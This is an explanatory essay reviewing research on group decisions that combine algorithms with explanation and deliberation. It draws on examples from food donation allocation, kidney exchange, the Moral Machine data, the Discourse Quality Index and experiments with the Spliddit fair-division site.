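# Group decisions that combine algorithmic optimisation, explanation and human deliberation

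## What the machine computes and what people expect from a group decision

Many groups now use algorithms to help them decide. Housemates use them to split rent, charities to share out donated food, and some cities to turn residents' opinions into a budget. The algorithm takes in what each person wants, needs or has voted for, and computes a result that is best by some stated measure. Besides a good result, the people involved usually expect to hear reasons, to have their say, and to be able to change an outcome that looks wrong. Research on combining algorithms with explanation and deliberation comes from computer science, economics, political theory and social psychology.

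Suppose a neighbourhood committee has $60,000 to share among a food bank, a youth club and a repair workshop, each with one member on the committee. Every $10,000 serves 60 people at the food bank, 30 at the youth club and 20 at the workshop. A program can compute a division at once if someone specifies the aim. If the aim is to serve as many people as possible, the whole fund goes to the food bank, which serves 360. If the aim is to maximise the number served by whichever project serves the fewest, the food bank gets $10,000, the club $20,000 and the workshop $30,000, and each serves 60 people, 180 in all. Each division is optimal for its aim, but the members will still argue, reasonably, because the calculation doesn't determine which aim is right.

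An algorithm's *objective* is the quantity it has to make as large or as small as possible. An *aggregation rule* is a fixed procedure that turns many people's votes or scores into one collective result. The committee could ask each member to propose a split and then average the proposals. It could also put a longer list of projects to local residents and apply the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the money to spend on projects that voter supports. Designers of these rules often start from *axioms*, which are precisely stated properties that a fair rule should have.

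A division can satisfy a fairness axiom and still look absurd. Suryanarayana, Sarne and Kraus (2022), in *Explainability in Mechanism Design*, describe three housemates who rent three rooms for $3 in total. Each values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. One solution charges the first housemate the full $3 and lets the other two live there free. It is *envy-free*, meaning that nobody would rather have another person's room at that person's price. The first housemate pays exactly what the room is worth to them, so they would gain nothing by swapping it for a free room they consider worthless. Hosseini (2024), in *The Fairness Fair*, attributes part of the problem to the difference between "fair for me" and "fair for all". Envy-freeness depends only on how people see their own share, but people also judge the whole division. In a bargaining experiment that Hosseini cites, they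 cared about inequality first and envy second.

*Deliberation* is discussion in which people give reasons, listen as equals and may change their minds before deciding. An arrangement has a *human in the loop* if people can supply, check or change what the algorithm does before its result takes effect. A *mechanism explanation* describes how the rule or algorithm works in general, in this case that the program searches for the split in which the worst-served project serves the most people. An *outcome explanation* explains why a particular result came out, for example that the youth club got $20,000 because any more would have come from the food bank or the workshop and left one of them serving fewer than 60 people.

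### What good discussion requires, and how to score it

Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, contrast "talk-centric" decisions with "vote-centric" ones, which take people's preferences as fixed and add them up. A program that computes a division from members' scores is vote-centric. The paper's standard for deliberation comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, including side effects, and that this acceptance must come from argument rather than imposition.

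Several norms follow. Every competent person may take part and raise any claim, free of coercion, and even the procedure is open to discussion. Speakers justify what they ask for. They consider the common good but may also argue from self-interest. The workshop's member, for example, may plead for the workshop if she can show that this fits with the good of the neighbourhood. Speakers respect the groups concerned, the demands of others and the arguments against their own position. They are ready to revise their first preferences and look for a compromise that all could accept, though they need not find one. Habermas also required sincerity, but Steenbergen and colleagues left it out because no observer can see a speaker's true preferences.

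They built the Discourse Quality Index from the remaining norms. Coders break a debate into speeches, keep those that contain a demand (a proposal about what the group should or should not decide), and score each one in seven categories.

| Category | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| Participation | 0: speaker suffers an interruption; 1: speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no link to the demand, or only illustrations; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more |
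| Content of justification | 0: interests of particular groups; 1: neutral; 2a: common good as the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: common good as help for the least advantaged |
| Respect for groups | 0: only negative remarks; 1: implicit respect; 2: at least one positive remark |
| Respect for others' demands | 0: only negative remarks; 1: implicit respect; 2: at least one positive remark |
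| Respect for counterarguments | 0: speaker ignores them; 1: mentions but disparages them; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: speaker holds to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs to another debate; 2: offers one that fits this debate |

The two versions of the common good closely resemble the committee's two possible objectives, the total served and the position of the worst off. Steenbergen and colleagues accept either version as an appeal to the common good and don't rank them, but whoever sets up the program has to choose one.

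The justification scale also illustrates how little a bare computed answer adds to a discussion. A member who says only that the workshop should get $30,000 scores 0. Adding "because the program worked it out" would probably earn a 1, since it gives a reason but doesn't link it to the demand. To score 2, the member has to explain why the worst-served project should come first.

Two of the index's designers tested it on a debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons, held on 27 February 1998 and lasting about five hours. Working separately, they picked out the same 56 speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgements, or 91.5%. They agreed on the level of justification 73.2% of the time. Coders who had not designed the index might agree less often. Every speech got a 1 for participation because no speaker complained of an interruption, and a 0 for constructive politics because none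 offered a compromise.

The index captures readiness to revise less well than the other norms. Coders can score an offer of compromise, but they cannot tell from the transcript when a member has changed their mind without saying so. Bächtiger and Lindell note that empirical research on deliberation has not produced threshold values for high and low quality, so the scores are better for comparing debates than for judging whether a single debate is good.

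### Control over the process and control over the outcome

*Procedural justice* is the perceived fairness of the way people reached a decision, as distinct from the fairness of the result. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began research on it in the 1970s and explained this perception in terms of two kinds of control. Process control is the power to influence which evidence and arguments the decision-maker considers, and decision control is the power to shape the result directly.

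MacCoun (2005) reviews three decades of this work in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* and sets out how much process control and decision control the parties have under different procedures. Parties who bargain keep both. In mediation they give up some process control but keep the decision. In an adversarial trial they give up the decision but present their own case, and before an all-powerful inquisitor they have neither kind of control. When Thibaut and Walker described several such procedures to American students without legal labels, a strong majority called the adversarial one the fairest. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) apply the scheme to algorithms in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, using *outcome control* to mean the power to appeal against or change a result once it exists. Committee members who enter scores and must then accept the computed result have almost no control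 of either the process or the decision.

There is good evidence that people want a hearing even when they could settle without one. In the 1980s New Jersey introduced compulsory but non-binding arbitration for car-accident claims of up to $15,000, hoping to reduce the load on its courts. The trial rate barely changed, but private settlements fell from 92% to 45% because people who would otherwise have settled took the hearing. The litigants' most common motive was to tell their side of the story, which they rated above winning or saving money. In a later study of arbitration in federal courts, also in MacCoun's review, litigants' decisions to accept an award were more strongly associated with how fair they found the procedure (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20).

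Why people care about having a say is less settled. Thibaut and Walker thought people value it because it improves their chances of a favourable outcome. The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind later argued that a respectful hearing also shows people that they count in the group. A machine with a well-designed input form could satisfy the first motive but do little for the second. In two experiments, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* found that people see proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human one. A hearing before the AI judge and a more interpretable decision narrowed the gap. People seemed to see the human judge as fairer mainly because they believed a human would be more accurate and thorough, which fits the first account somewhat better.

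Other researchers doubt that procedure matters so much. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, argue that acceptance depends mostly on whether people like the outcome, and that democratic governments can achieve little through procedure. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, argue that the effect of a fair procedure depends on how favourable the outcome is. Strong moral convictions can also override procedure. MacCoun cites an experiment in which participants who had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence saw a conviction as unfair, however fair the trial. He also warns that the wish to be heard leaves people open to manipulation. A chair who lets everyone speak and then runs the program exactly as planned may win more acceptance than the process deserves.

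### Where people can enter

The earliest point of entry is the choice of objective. In the committee's case, that choice alone changes the food bank's allocation by $50,000. It is often made before the members meet, when someone buys or configures the software.

The input comes next, and it can include scores, needs, constraints, or the weight of each consideration. Control over this input is called process control. Lee and colleagues point out that it raises a difficulty for groups that a single user never faces, because one member's change alters everybody's result. The group must therefore first decide how much control each member gets.

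The third point is reading the explanation, which gives members no control by itself. But members who do not know how their scores became dollars can hardly spot a mistake. Lee and colleagues also distinguish the clarity of a standard from its validity, since people may understand what the program did and still think it was the wrong thing to do.

Members may then be able to change the result. This lets them use facts the program didn't have, such as a grant the workshop won last week. It also lets status and personality influence the decision, which the formula was meant to prevent. In laboratory sessions where groups divided food items, Lee and colleagues had members adjust the computed division alone before adjusting it together, so that each had time to understand the result first.

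A veto is the crudest option, because it removes one result without supplying another. The committee needs to know beforehand whether a veto leads to a second run, a vote or no money for anyone. The member who would lose least from that fallback has the most bargaining power.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) offers some evidence that explanations improve people's sense that they have received fair information, and that the chance to contest a decision improves their view of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect, possibly because it gives control to someone other than the person affected.

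### Which human?

In public services the human in the loop is typically an official who signs off. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, take the example of a job centre. An algorithm predicts each job seeker's chance of finding work and recommends a measure, such as a funded course, and a caseworker makes the final decision. Above the caseworker is a strategic decision-maker, perhaps a ministry, which chose the algorithm to pursue goals for society as a whole. It looks for the algorithm A with the highest value of

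F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A)

Here g is the main objective, each ρ is a statistic about society, such as the change in unemployment among women, and each weight w sets how much that statistic counts. The caseworker meets each person and knows things about them that the data leave out. She may correct a recommendation out of expertise or prejudice. Either way, many corrections can together undo the balance that the weights were meant to set. If nothing limits her corrections, the ministry has no control over the values that the system puts into practice.

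To see how much freedom this takes, Tschiatschek and colleagues ran a simulation on a standard set of 506 Boston housing records. They looked for other weights that would have led to the same decisions in all but 1% of cases, and found a wide range. An overseer free to change one decision in a hundred could therefore be acting on any of those weights. But if very different weights lead to the same decision in 99% of cases, the choice of weights also made little difference to most of the people concerned.

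A second simulation gave each overseer the ministry's objective but only part of the population. One fairness measure improved and another got worse, by amounts hardly larger than the statistical error. These results are weaker than the argument behind the simulation, which is that a statistic about the whole population depends on every overseer's decisions, so overseers may miss the overall goal even if each does their best locally. Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest telling overseers which values they are supposed to realise and showing them running figures on the decisions made elsewhere.

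Group members can also fill the human role themselves. Lee and colleagues began their work after a city office in the United States asked for a tool that non-profit organisations could use to share food donations among themselves. In such a group, the same people supply the input and live with the result, although the families who will eat the food still have no part in the decision.

*Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) proposes involving more people in decisions about contentious public policy. It uses the plural "publics" because groups with competing interests rarely form one body, and because a public forms only in response to an issue. Its example is COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Officials may care most about its accuracy, and defendants about how often it wrongly marks someone as dangerous. The paper proposes bringing the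 groups together to expose the conflict, having them write a joint policy proposal instead of taking a majority vote, and comparing their decisions before and after to see whether the discussion changed them. It is a position paper and reports no trial of the idea.

In *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) did try something similar. They object that a lone overseer stands in for all of society and usually lacks the power to question the system's assumptions, and that schemes for collecting society's values tend to assume it has a single set. In 2024 they held workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin on how the European Union should manage AI's effects on work, with between 12 and about 30 participants each. Participants could consult a chatbot only as a group, by agreeing on one prompt that a facilitator typed in. The chatbot was built on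 GPT-4, a large language model (an AI system trained on text that can write, summarise and converse) that newer models have long since overtaken.

The rule slowed everyone down by design. In several sessions it led participants to discuss what they wanted to know before they turned to solutions, and they treated the chatbot's flat policy summaries as something to criticise. The evidence consists of field notes and interviews with the facilitators. There was no comparison group, and no real decision depended on the result.

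### Why a group needs explanation more than a single user does

Someone who asks a navigation app for the fastest route knows the objective and shares it. Kraus, Azaria and colleagues (2019) argue in *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* that explanation matters more when the objective depends on other people's preferences, which the user cannot see. In their example, Bob shares a taxi with Alice for $25 and is annoyed that she gets out first. It may help him to learn that her stop adds 5 minutes to his trip, while dropping him first would add 15 to hers. But explaining a decision to one member of a group often reveals something about another. It may help Bob more to learn that Alice teaches at eight and would be late, but this tells a stranger where she will be at that time.

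The explanation of a group decision also has to withstand a challenge that rarely arises with one user. A bank can tell a rejected loan applicant what to change to get a better answer next time. Suryanarayana and colleagues point out that someone who loses a group decision has no such remedy, since the result depended on what others wanted. And because no single aggregation rule satisfies every reasonable demand of fairness, the loser can always name another rule. The explanation therefore has to cover the flaws of the alternatives as well as the merits of the result.

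The food bank's member can say that serving 360 people is better than serving 180, and she is right about the arithmetic. Unlike a single user who dislikes a recommendation, she cannot ignore the result, because the division binds all three projects or none. The committee needs *losers' consent* from her, the acceptance of a decision as legitimate by those whose preferred option lost. Proving that the program reached its objective will not secure her consent if she never agreed to that objective. Suryanarayana and colleagues report that, in voting experiments, explanations often had the most effect on the participants who liked the winner least.

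## Building the objective from people's own judgements

Few people can say exactly how much extra driving is justified to reach a poorer neighbourhood, but most can say which of two concrete cases they would choose. Several research teams have therefore built an algorithm's objective from such choices instead of asking a group to write one down. They fitted a formula to the choices and had the algorithm select the option that the formula scored highest.

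*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of trying this at 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Employees called dispatchers chose a recipient for each donation by hand, over 100 times on a busy day. They often based the choice on convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. The staff wanted to spread donations more fairly but were unsure how much extra driving to accept.

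### A model of each participant

The researchers recruited three staff members, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple) and six donors. Only 15 of the 23 finished every session. The people who eat the food took no part, partly because the non-profit had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations represented them.

In the first session, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which one in each pair should get a donation. The descriptions covered travel time, the number of clients, the neighbourhood's income, poverty and access to fresh food, the recipient's past donations, and the type of food on offer. The researchers left out the recipient's address and type, in case participants used them to guess the clients' race, age or gender.

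From the answers, a program learned a model of each participant. The model multiplies each factor by a weight and adds up the results. If β is the participant's list of weights and x is the list of a recipient's factors, the score is β·x. People waver, so the model also adds random noise to every score. The probability that the participant picks x over another recipient z is then

P(x over z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

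where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Two recipients with equal scores each have a 50% chance. A lead of 0.1 raises the chance to 54%, and a lead of 1 raises it to 84%. The program looks for the weights that make the participant's actual answers most probable.

In the second session, participants wrote their own rule by giving points to each factor. Thirteen then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned model. In the third session, they compared the two models without knowing which was which and picked one to represent them. Ten of 15 picked the learned model. Among the 14 participants with full data, the learned models predicted 83% of new answers on average and the handwritten rules 78%. But the learned models' accuracy ranged from 56%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, to 94%.

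A shelter director chose his own rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers, while the learned model predicted 90%. He thought policy should rest on principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers. If he was right to distrust them, the learned model was more accurate only because it reproduced his mistakes.

### Combining the rankings

When a donation comes in, the program uses each participant's model to rank all the eligible recipients. It combines the rankings with a Borda count, in which each ranking of m options gives m − 1 points to the first, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last. The option with the most points wins.

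All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. On average, they proposed giving staff 46 of every 100 votes, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Suppose, for simplicity, that each group has a single model and that a donation could go to a pantry, a shelter or an after-school club.

| Group | Votes | Ranking | Pantry | Shelter | Club |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
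| Staff | 46 | pantry, shelter, club | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | shelter, club, pantry | 0 | 48 | 24 |
| Volunteers | 19 | pantry, shelter, club | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | shelter, pantry, club | 11 | 22 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 141 | 135 | 24 |

The pantry wins. If each group had one vote, the shelter would win by 6 points to 5, with exactly the same rankings.

A dispatcher still makes the final choice, from a screen that lists the top twelve recipients. For each recipient, the screen shows the factors on which it ranks in the top 10%, its Borda score against the highest possible score, and its average rank in each group. Seven participants asked to see each group's first choice as well, because the top twelve often included none of them.

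Participants also saw graphs of every group's average model. Eight felt reassured that others shared their principles. One volunteer, who cared most about poverty and access to food, discovered that the staff gave these little weight. She trusted the organisation less afterwards but still called the algorithm fair.

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made. The Gini index, which runs from 0 for equal shares to 100 if one recipient gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. The median poverty rate in the recipients' neighbourhoods rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip shortened from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Picking recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so an even spread alone is easy to achieve. The more impressive result is that the algorithm favoured poorer areas without adding to the driving.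 However, the test replayed old records, included only some of the constraints that dispatchers had faced, and did not let recipients turn donations down.

### Virtual democracy and kidney exchange

The food project built on an approach called virtual democracy, in which models of absent voters stand in for them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a self-driving car that has lost its brakes and must hit one group of people or another. The data came from the Moral Machine website, where 1.3 million visitors had made 18 million choices between such outcomes.

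The procedure has four steps: collect comparisons, learn a β for each voter with the formula above, summarise all the voters in one model, and use that model to decide. The summary is needed because a car in an emergency has no time to evaluate 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues average everyone's weights in advance, and the car takes the option with the highest average score.

They proved that the choice of voting rule then hardly matters. The option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never harms an option when voters move it up their rankings. The Borda count and plurality voting are both such rules. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the result to other definitions of one option beating another, including majority preference.

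This agreement has a drawback, because averaging the weights is itself an aggregation rule. In this model, a voter whose answers follow a strict pattern gets larger weights than one who wavers, and so has more influence on the average. The food project avoids this by turning each model into a ranking and then combining the rankings.

On the Moral Machine data, the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count over the individual models in 98.2% of choices between two options and 95.1% of choices among ten. These figures measure how much is lost by averaging, not how well the models represent the visitors, who made only about 14 comparisons each. In a simulation with artificial voters, Noothigattu and colleagues found that models learned from 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 comparisons. They expect much of the error to cancel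 out across voters.

People may also answer strategically. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* ends by calling for safeguards against people who lie about their preferences or vote several times. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues think lying would gain people little in their system, since each model affects many decisions that nobody can foresee, but they have not tested this.

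*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) uses people's judgements much more narrowly, to break ties. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and sometimes several sets allow the same number.

The researchers first asked 100 online participants which facts about a patient ought to count. Age, health behaviour and general health came out on top. Another 289 people then compared eight patient profiles, each describing someone as 30 or 70 years old, a rare or heavy drinker, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission. The team used the Bradley–Terry model to give each profile i a single score p for the whole sample:

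P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The young, healthy patient who rarely drank got a score of 1.00, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer got 0.24. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the healthy patient in 81% of cases (1.00/1.24).

The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then runs again to maximise the total score of the patients who receive a kidney, without going below that number. In simulations of five years of matching, the original and adapted versions both matched about 62% of pairs, but the adapted version matched patients with the best profile nearly twice as often as those with the worst. Almost all the change was among pairs with blood types that are hard to match.

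Noothigattu and colleagues objected that the scores in an earlier version of this work measure the wrong thing. If people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's score is nine times as high, but society doesn't necessarily place nine times the value on saving them. This would be a serious problem if the algorithm could sacrifice several low-scoring patients for one with a high score, but it uses the scores only to break ties. Freedman and colleagues found that the matches hardly changed when they replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order. They don't recommend their scores for real use, and would want doctors, patients and donors to help set them.

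### Do people repeat their own choices?

All three projects assume that people's judgements are stable enough to be learned from dozens of answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking the same people to make the same kidney-allocation choices up to ten times in two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six that were repeated every time with the patients and their details in a new order.

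In the larger of two studies, 52 of the 82 recruits answered enough questions to be included. They gave their own most common answer about 99% of the time on three easy choices and 86 to 88% of the time on three contested ones. The lowest possible figure is 50%. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six choices.

People don't seem to answer inconsistently out of haste, since they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one contested pair, those answers took a mean of 13.7 seconds, against 9.1 for the usual choice. People wavered most when their own model gave the two patients similar scores. The choice formulas predict this, since they treat close calls as nearly random. But the wavering makes learning harder, because close calls carry the most information about a person's weights.

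The formulas assume that a person's weights stay the same from day to day. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. On average, the predictions of two models of the same person matched for 79.6% of pairs, and those of models of two different people for 73.4%. Some of the mismatch arises because each model was trained on so few answers. Even for a simulated person who always followed one fixed rule, the models' predictions matched for only 88.6% of pairs. The nine-point gap between this figure and the 79.6% for real people suggests that people weigh things differently on different days. But the sample was small and mostly American, and the participants had nothing at stake.

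Averaging over a large group can reduce the effect of this inconsistency, but it helps little when opinion is evenly split. For one contested pair of patients, 52.9% of all answers favoured the same patient, and individuals departed from their usual choice about 14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues recommend asking the same questions on different days when the decision is serious. The food project reports no such test, so its accuracy figures can't be used to tell whether errors came from a poor model or from participants' inconsistent answers.

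### Choosing the rule as well

Even with a perfect model of every member, someone would still have to choose how to combine the models. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues chose the Borda count themselves, because it is simple and works well with noisy rankings, and then asked participants what they thought of it. Several liked it and called it democratic, but three found it hard to think of any alternative.

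A group could instead start from the axioms it wants a rule to satisfy. *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) analyses Voting by Axioms, a procedure that Schmidtlein and Endriss proposed in 2023. The group puts its axioms in order. After the vote, it goes down the list to the first axiom that leaves only one possible outcome, and adopts that outcome. The procedure always produces an outcome if the last axiom on the list always leaves exactly one.

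Abramowitz and Mattei prove that the resulting decisions can violate the axioms used to produce them. Their abstract example fits a committee that can fund either a youth club or a workshop, and whose votes can come out in two ways.

| Rule | Outcome if votes come out as A | Outcome if votes come out as B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule 1 | club | club |
| Rule 2 | club | workshop |
| Rule 3 | workshop | club |

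Suppose the top axiom is "use rule 1 or rule 2" and the next is "use rule 3". If the votes come out as A, the top axiom allows only the club. If they come out as B, it allows either project, so the committee applies the next axiom, which also selects the club. The committee funds the club whatever the votes, so it is actually using rule 1. Yet in case B it would justify the decision by an axiom that requires rule 3. Members who backed that axiom would get the outcome they wanted but a false account of why it was chosen. This problem cannot arise if every axiom concerns only the fit between votes and outcome, such as the requirement that no other outcome would please someone more without pleasing anyone less.

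The committee also has to decide which axioms go on the list and in what order. If it votes on that, it needs a rule for the vote, then a rule for choosing that rule, and so on. A small version of this regress arose in the food project. Participants proposed voting weights for the groups, and the researchers took a plain average of the proposals without a vote on whether to use an average. Every participant therefore had an equal say in setting the weights, although the resulting weights were unequal.

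A group can safely stop the regress when all the remaining options would lead to the same result, which is why Noothigattu and colleagues' theorem is useful in practice. When the options would lead to different results, as with the two sets of weights in the Borda example, members have to agree on one option or accept someone's authority to choose.

### Reasons, context and second thoughts

A learned weight records what someone favoured but not why. One of the food project's volunteers had sometimes preferred large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing out a rule, the volunteer decided that size should not matter, and then answered new questions to test this. Eight of the 23 participants never compared their learned model with a rule of their own, so any such inconsistencies probably remained in their models.

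The form of the question also affected the answers. One staff member thought of real deliveries and gave weight to travel time when she compared pairs of recipients, but favoured poor neighbourhoods when she wrote a rule. She eventually chose the model learned from her comparisons because it was more practical, but a different format could have given the algorithm a different objective. She also valued the dispatcher's final say, since a dispatcher might know that one recipient loves peaches and makes pies with them.

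The kidney study had a similar gap. Participants had to judge patients with skin cancer in remission without expert advice on how long such patients tend to live. Freedman and colleagues say that whoever sets real priorities should have that advice.

Discussion could supply some of the missing reasons, but it also has drawbacks. In *Better Together*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave eight groups and twelve individuals written explanations of an algorithm that scores job seekers, and asked whether an employment office should use it. The groups reached a shared understanding and found arguments on both sides. The individuals studied the explanations in more depth and did better on the test questions, but they missed having others to talk to.

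Participants in the food project mostly built their models alone. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared a great deal about travel time. When she saw that their models gave it less weight than she had expected, she began to question her own weighting. By then she had chosen the model that would represent her, and the procedure had no set round for revising it.

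## Dividing goods by algorithm, then letting the group change the result

A group can also leave everyone's input unchanged and revise the result. The main experiments on this used Spliddit, a free website that helps people split rent, taxi fares, chores, belongings and credit for joint work. The computer scientist Ariel Procaccia and his students at Carnegie Mellon University launched it in November 2014. By 2018 it had served more than 130,000 users, according to *Fairly Allocating Many Goods with Few Queries* (2018). The site promised "indisputable fairness guarantees", a phrase that *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) quotes with approval, but about a third of the people who tried it in the laboratory rated the results as less than fair.

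### How Spliddit divides goods

Each person divides 1,000 points among the items, giving more to those they want more. The site values a bundle of items at the sum of their points. Acharya and de Raaij (2026) point out in *Indivisible Goods*, lecture notes from Procaccia's course at Harvard, that this sum can be wrong, since a single sock is worth little without its pair and a fifth apple adds less than the first. But the shortcut is hard to avoid, because ten items form 1,023 possible bundles, too many for people to score.

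Suppose Ann and Ben have a bar of chocolate and three other snacks to share.

| | Chocolate | Crisps | Nuts | Popcorn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann's points | 700 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ben's points | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Spliddit gives Ann the chocolate, worth 700 points to her, and Ben the other three snacks, worth 900 to him. The division is envy-free, because Ann values Ben's three snacks at 300 and Ben values the chocolate at 100. It is also *efficient*, meaning no other division gives one of them more points without giving the other fewer.

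A weaker standard, the *maximin share*, is useful when no envy-free division exists. Ann's maximin share is the most she can guarantee herself if she sorts the items into two bundles and Ben chooses first. She does best by putting the chocolate in one bundle and everything else in the other, which guarantees her 300 points. Ben would pair the chocolate with one snack, which guarantees him 400. Ann and Ben both get far more than their maximin shares. With more people, each person imagines making as many bundles as there are people and choosing last.

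Yet Ann gets one item and Ben gets three. Giving them two each could also meet the guarantees. If Ben gave Ann the nuts, she would have 800 points and he would have 600, neither would envy the other, and the division would still be efficient. Spliddit chooses between such divisions by multiplying together the points that people get from their own bundles and taking the highest product. The current division gives 700 × 900 = 630,000, while moving the nuts to Ann gives 800 × 600 = 480,000.

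*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) describes maximising the product of the values people place on their shares as a compromise between maximising the total value and maximising the smallest. The product is zero if anyone gets nothing, so the rule gives everyone something whenever possible. Spliddit adopted this rule on 24 May 2016. Its previous rule looked for an envy-free division, used weaker fairness standards if there was none, and then maximised total points.

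In January 2016, a man who was dividing more than 30 pieces of inherited furniture with his three brothers wrote to the site about an odd result. He had tried a case with three people and five items, in which everyone gave every item 200 points. One person got three items and the others got one each. Every possible division had the same total value, and this one gave everyone their maximin share of 200, so the older rule did not favour a more even split. The product rule does, because a 3–1–1 split gives 600 × 200 × 200 = 24 million and a 2–2–1 split gives 400 × 400 × 200 = 32 million.

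Pairs originally used a separate method that gave both people equal points but usually required splitting an item. Under that method, Ann would have received half of one of Ben's snacks, leaving each with 750 points.

Even the product rule can't guarantee envy-freeness, which is impossible when there is only one item and two people want it. It guarantees *envy-freeness up to one good*: if one person envies another, removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. It doesn't guarantee everyone a full maximin share either, and in some cases with three or more people, no division can provide one. In 1,281 cases from the site, Caragiannis and colleagues found that the rule gave everyone their full maximin share more than 95% of the time and never less than three-quarters of it. The proven minimum for three people is half. Three-quarters is the lowest share observed in those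 cases, though Lee and colleagues later presented it as a guarantee.

### Provably fair results that people found unfair

In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) first had 55 people use Spliddit in groups of two to five, over 20 sessions. Twenty-four of them divided real snacks, and eight divided a $10 prize according to what each had contributed to a guessing game. The other 23 divided the rent or the chores of an imaginary shared home. In half the sessions, people talked about their preferences before entering them.

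On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of their own result 5.04 on average and the fairness of the whole group's result 4.95. But 30% rated their own result 4 or lower, and 36% did so for the group's result. Lee and Baykal count these people as finding the results less than fair, although 4 is the middle of the scale and some of them may have been neutral. The snack groups also used the older rule, since the sessions took place in late 2015.

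The second study compared Spliddit with discussion. In 33 sessions, 103 people divided the chores needed to get a kitchen ready for an imaginary party, then did them. The chores included mopping the floor, washing 11 dishes and sorting scattered academic papers. Sixteen groups (50 people) divided the work with Spliddit, and the other 17 (53 people) had up to ten minutes to talk it over. People rated their own share of the work 6 on average after discussion and 4.76 after Spliddit. The gap was wider for the group's result, which they rated 6 after discussion and 4 after Spliddit. Doing the chores didn't change these ratings.

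These are large effects, but the comparison put the algorithm at a disadvantage. Spliddit's users couldn't see one another's preferences, got little help in understanding the result and had no chance to change it. The discussion groups had all three advantages, so the study can't show which of them mattered.

The more people knew about programming, the less fair they found their own Spliddit result compared with one reached by discussion, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). Lee and Baykal had expected people who could program to find the algorithm fairer. Those with more programming knowledge may have expected to steer the result through their input and been disappointed, or they may have known more about what such systems get wrong.

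### Explanation first, then control

The 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues examined some of these elements separately. In a laboratory, 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven divided food items worth $1 to $5 that they could take home. Each group had one and a half to two times as many items as people, so members often could not receive equal numbers of items. Every group went through the same three phases.

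1. Members entered their points without talking to each other, saw who had received what, and rated the fairness of the result.
2. They read a step-by-step account of the algorithm's standards, which is a mechanism explanation. Then they saw an outcome explanation, a table with a column for each person and a row for each item. The cells showed the points that each person had entered, with the items they had received highlighted and their total at the bottom. They rated the result again.
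3. Each member could click on cells to try out other divisions and watch the totals change. The group then discussed the division around a shared screen and could change it. Members gave their final ratings and went to separate rooms for interviews.

Lee and colleagues split the participants by their first rating. Those who gave 6 or 7 count as "initially fair" in the table below, and the rest as "initially less fair".

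| Average rating (1–7) | Result only | After explanation | After adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own result, initially fair (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own result, initially less fair (27) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
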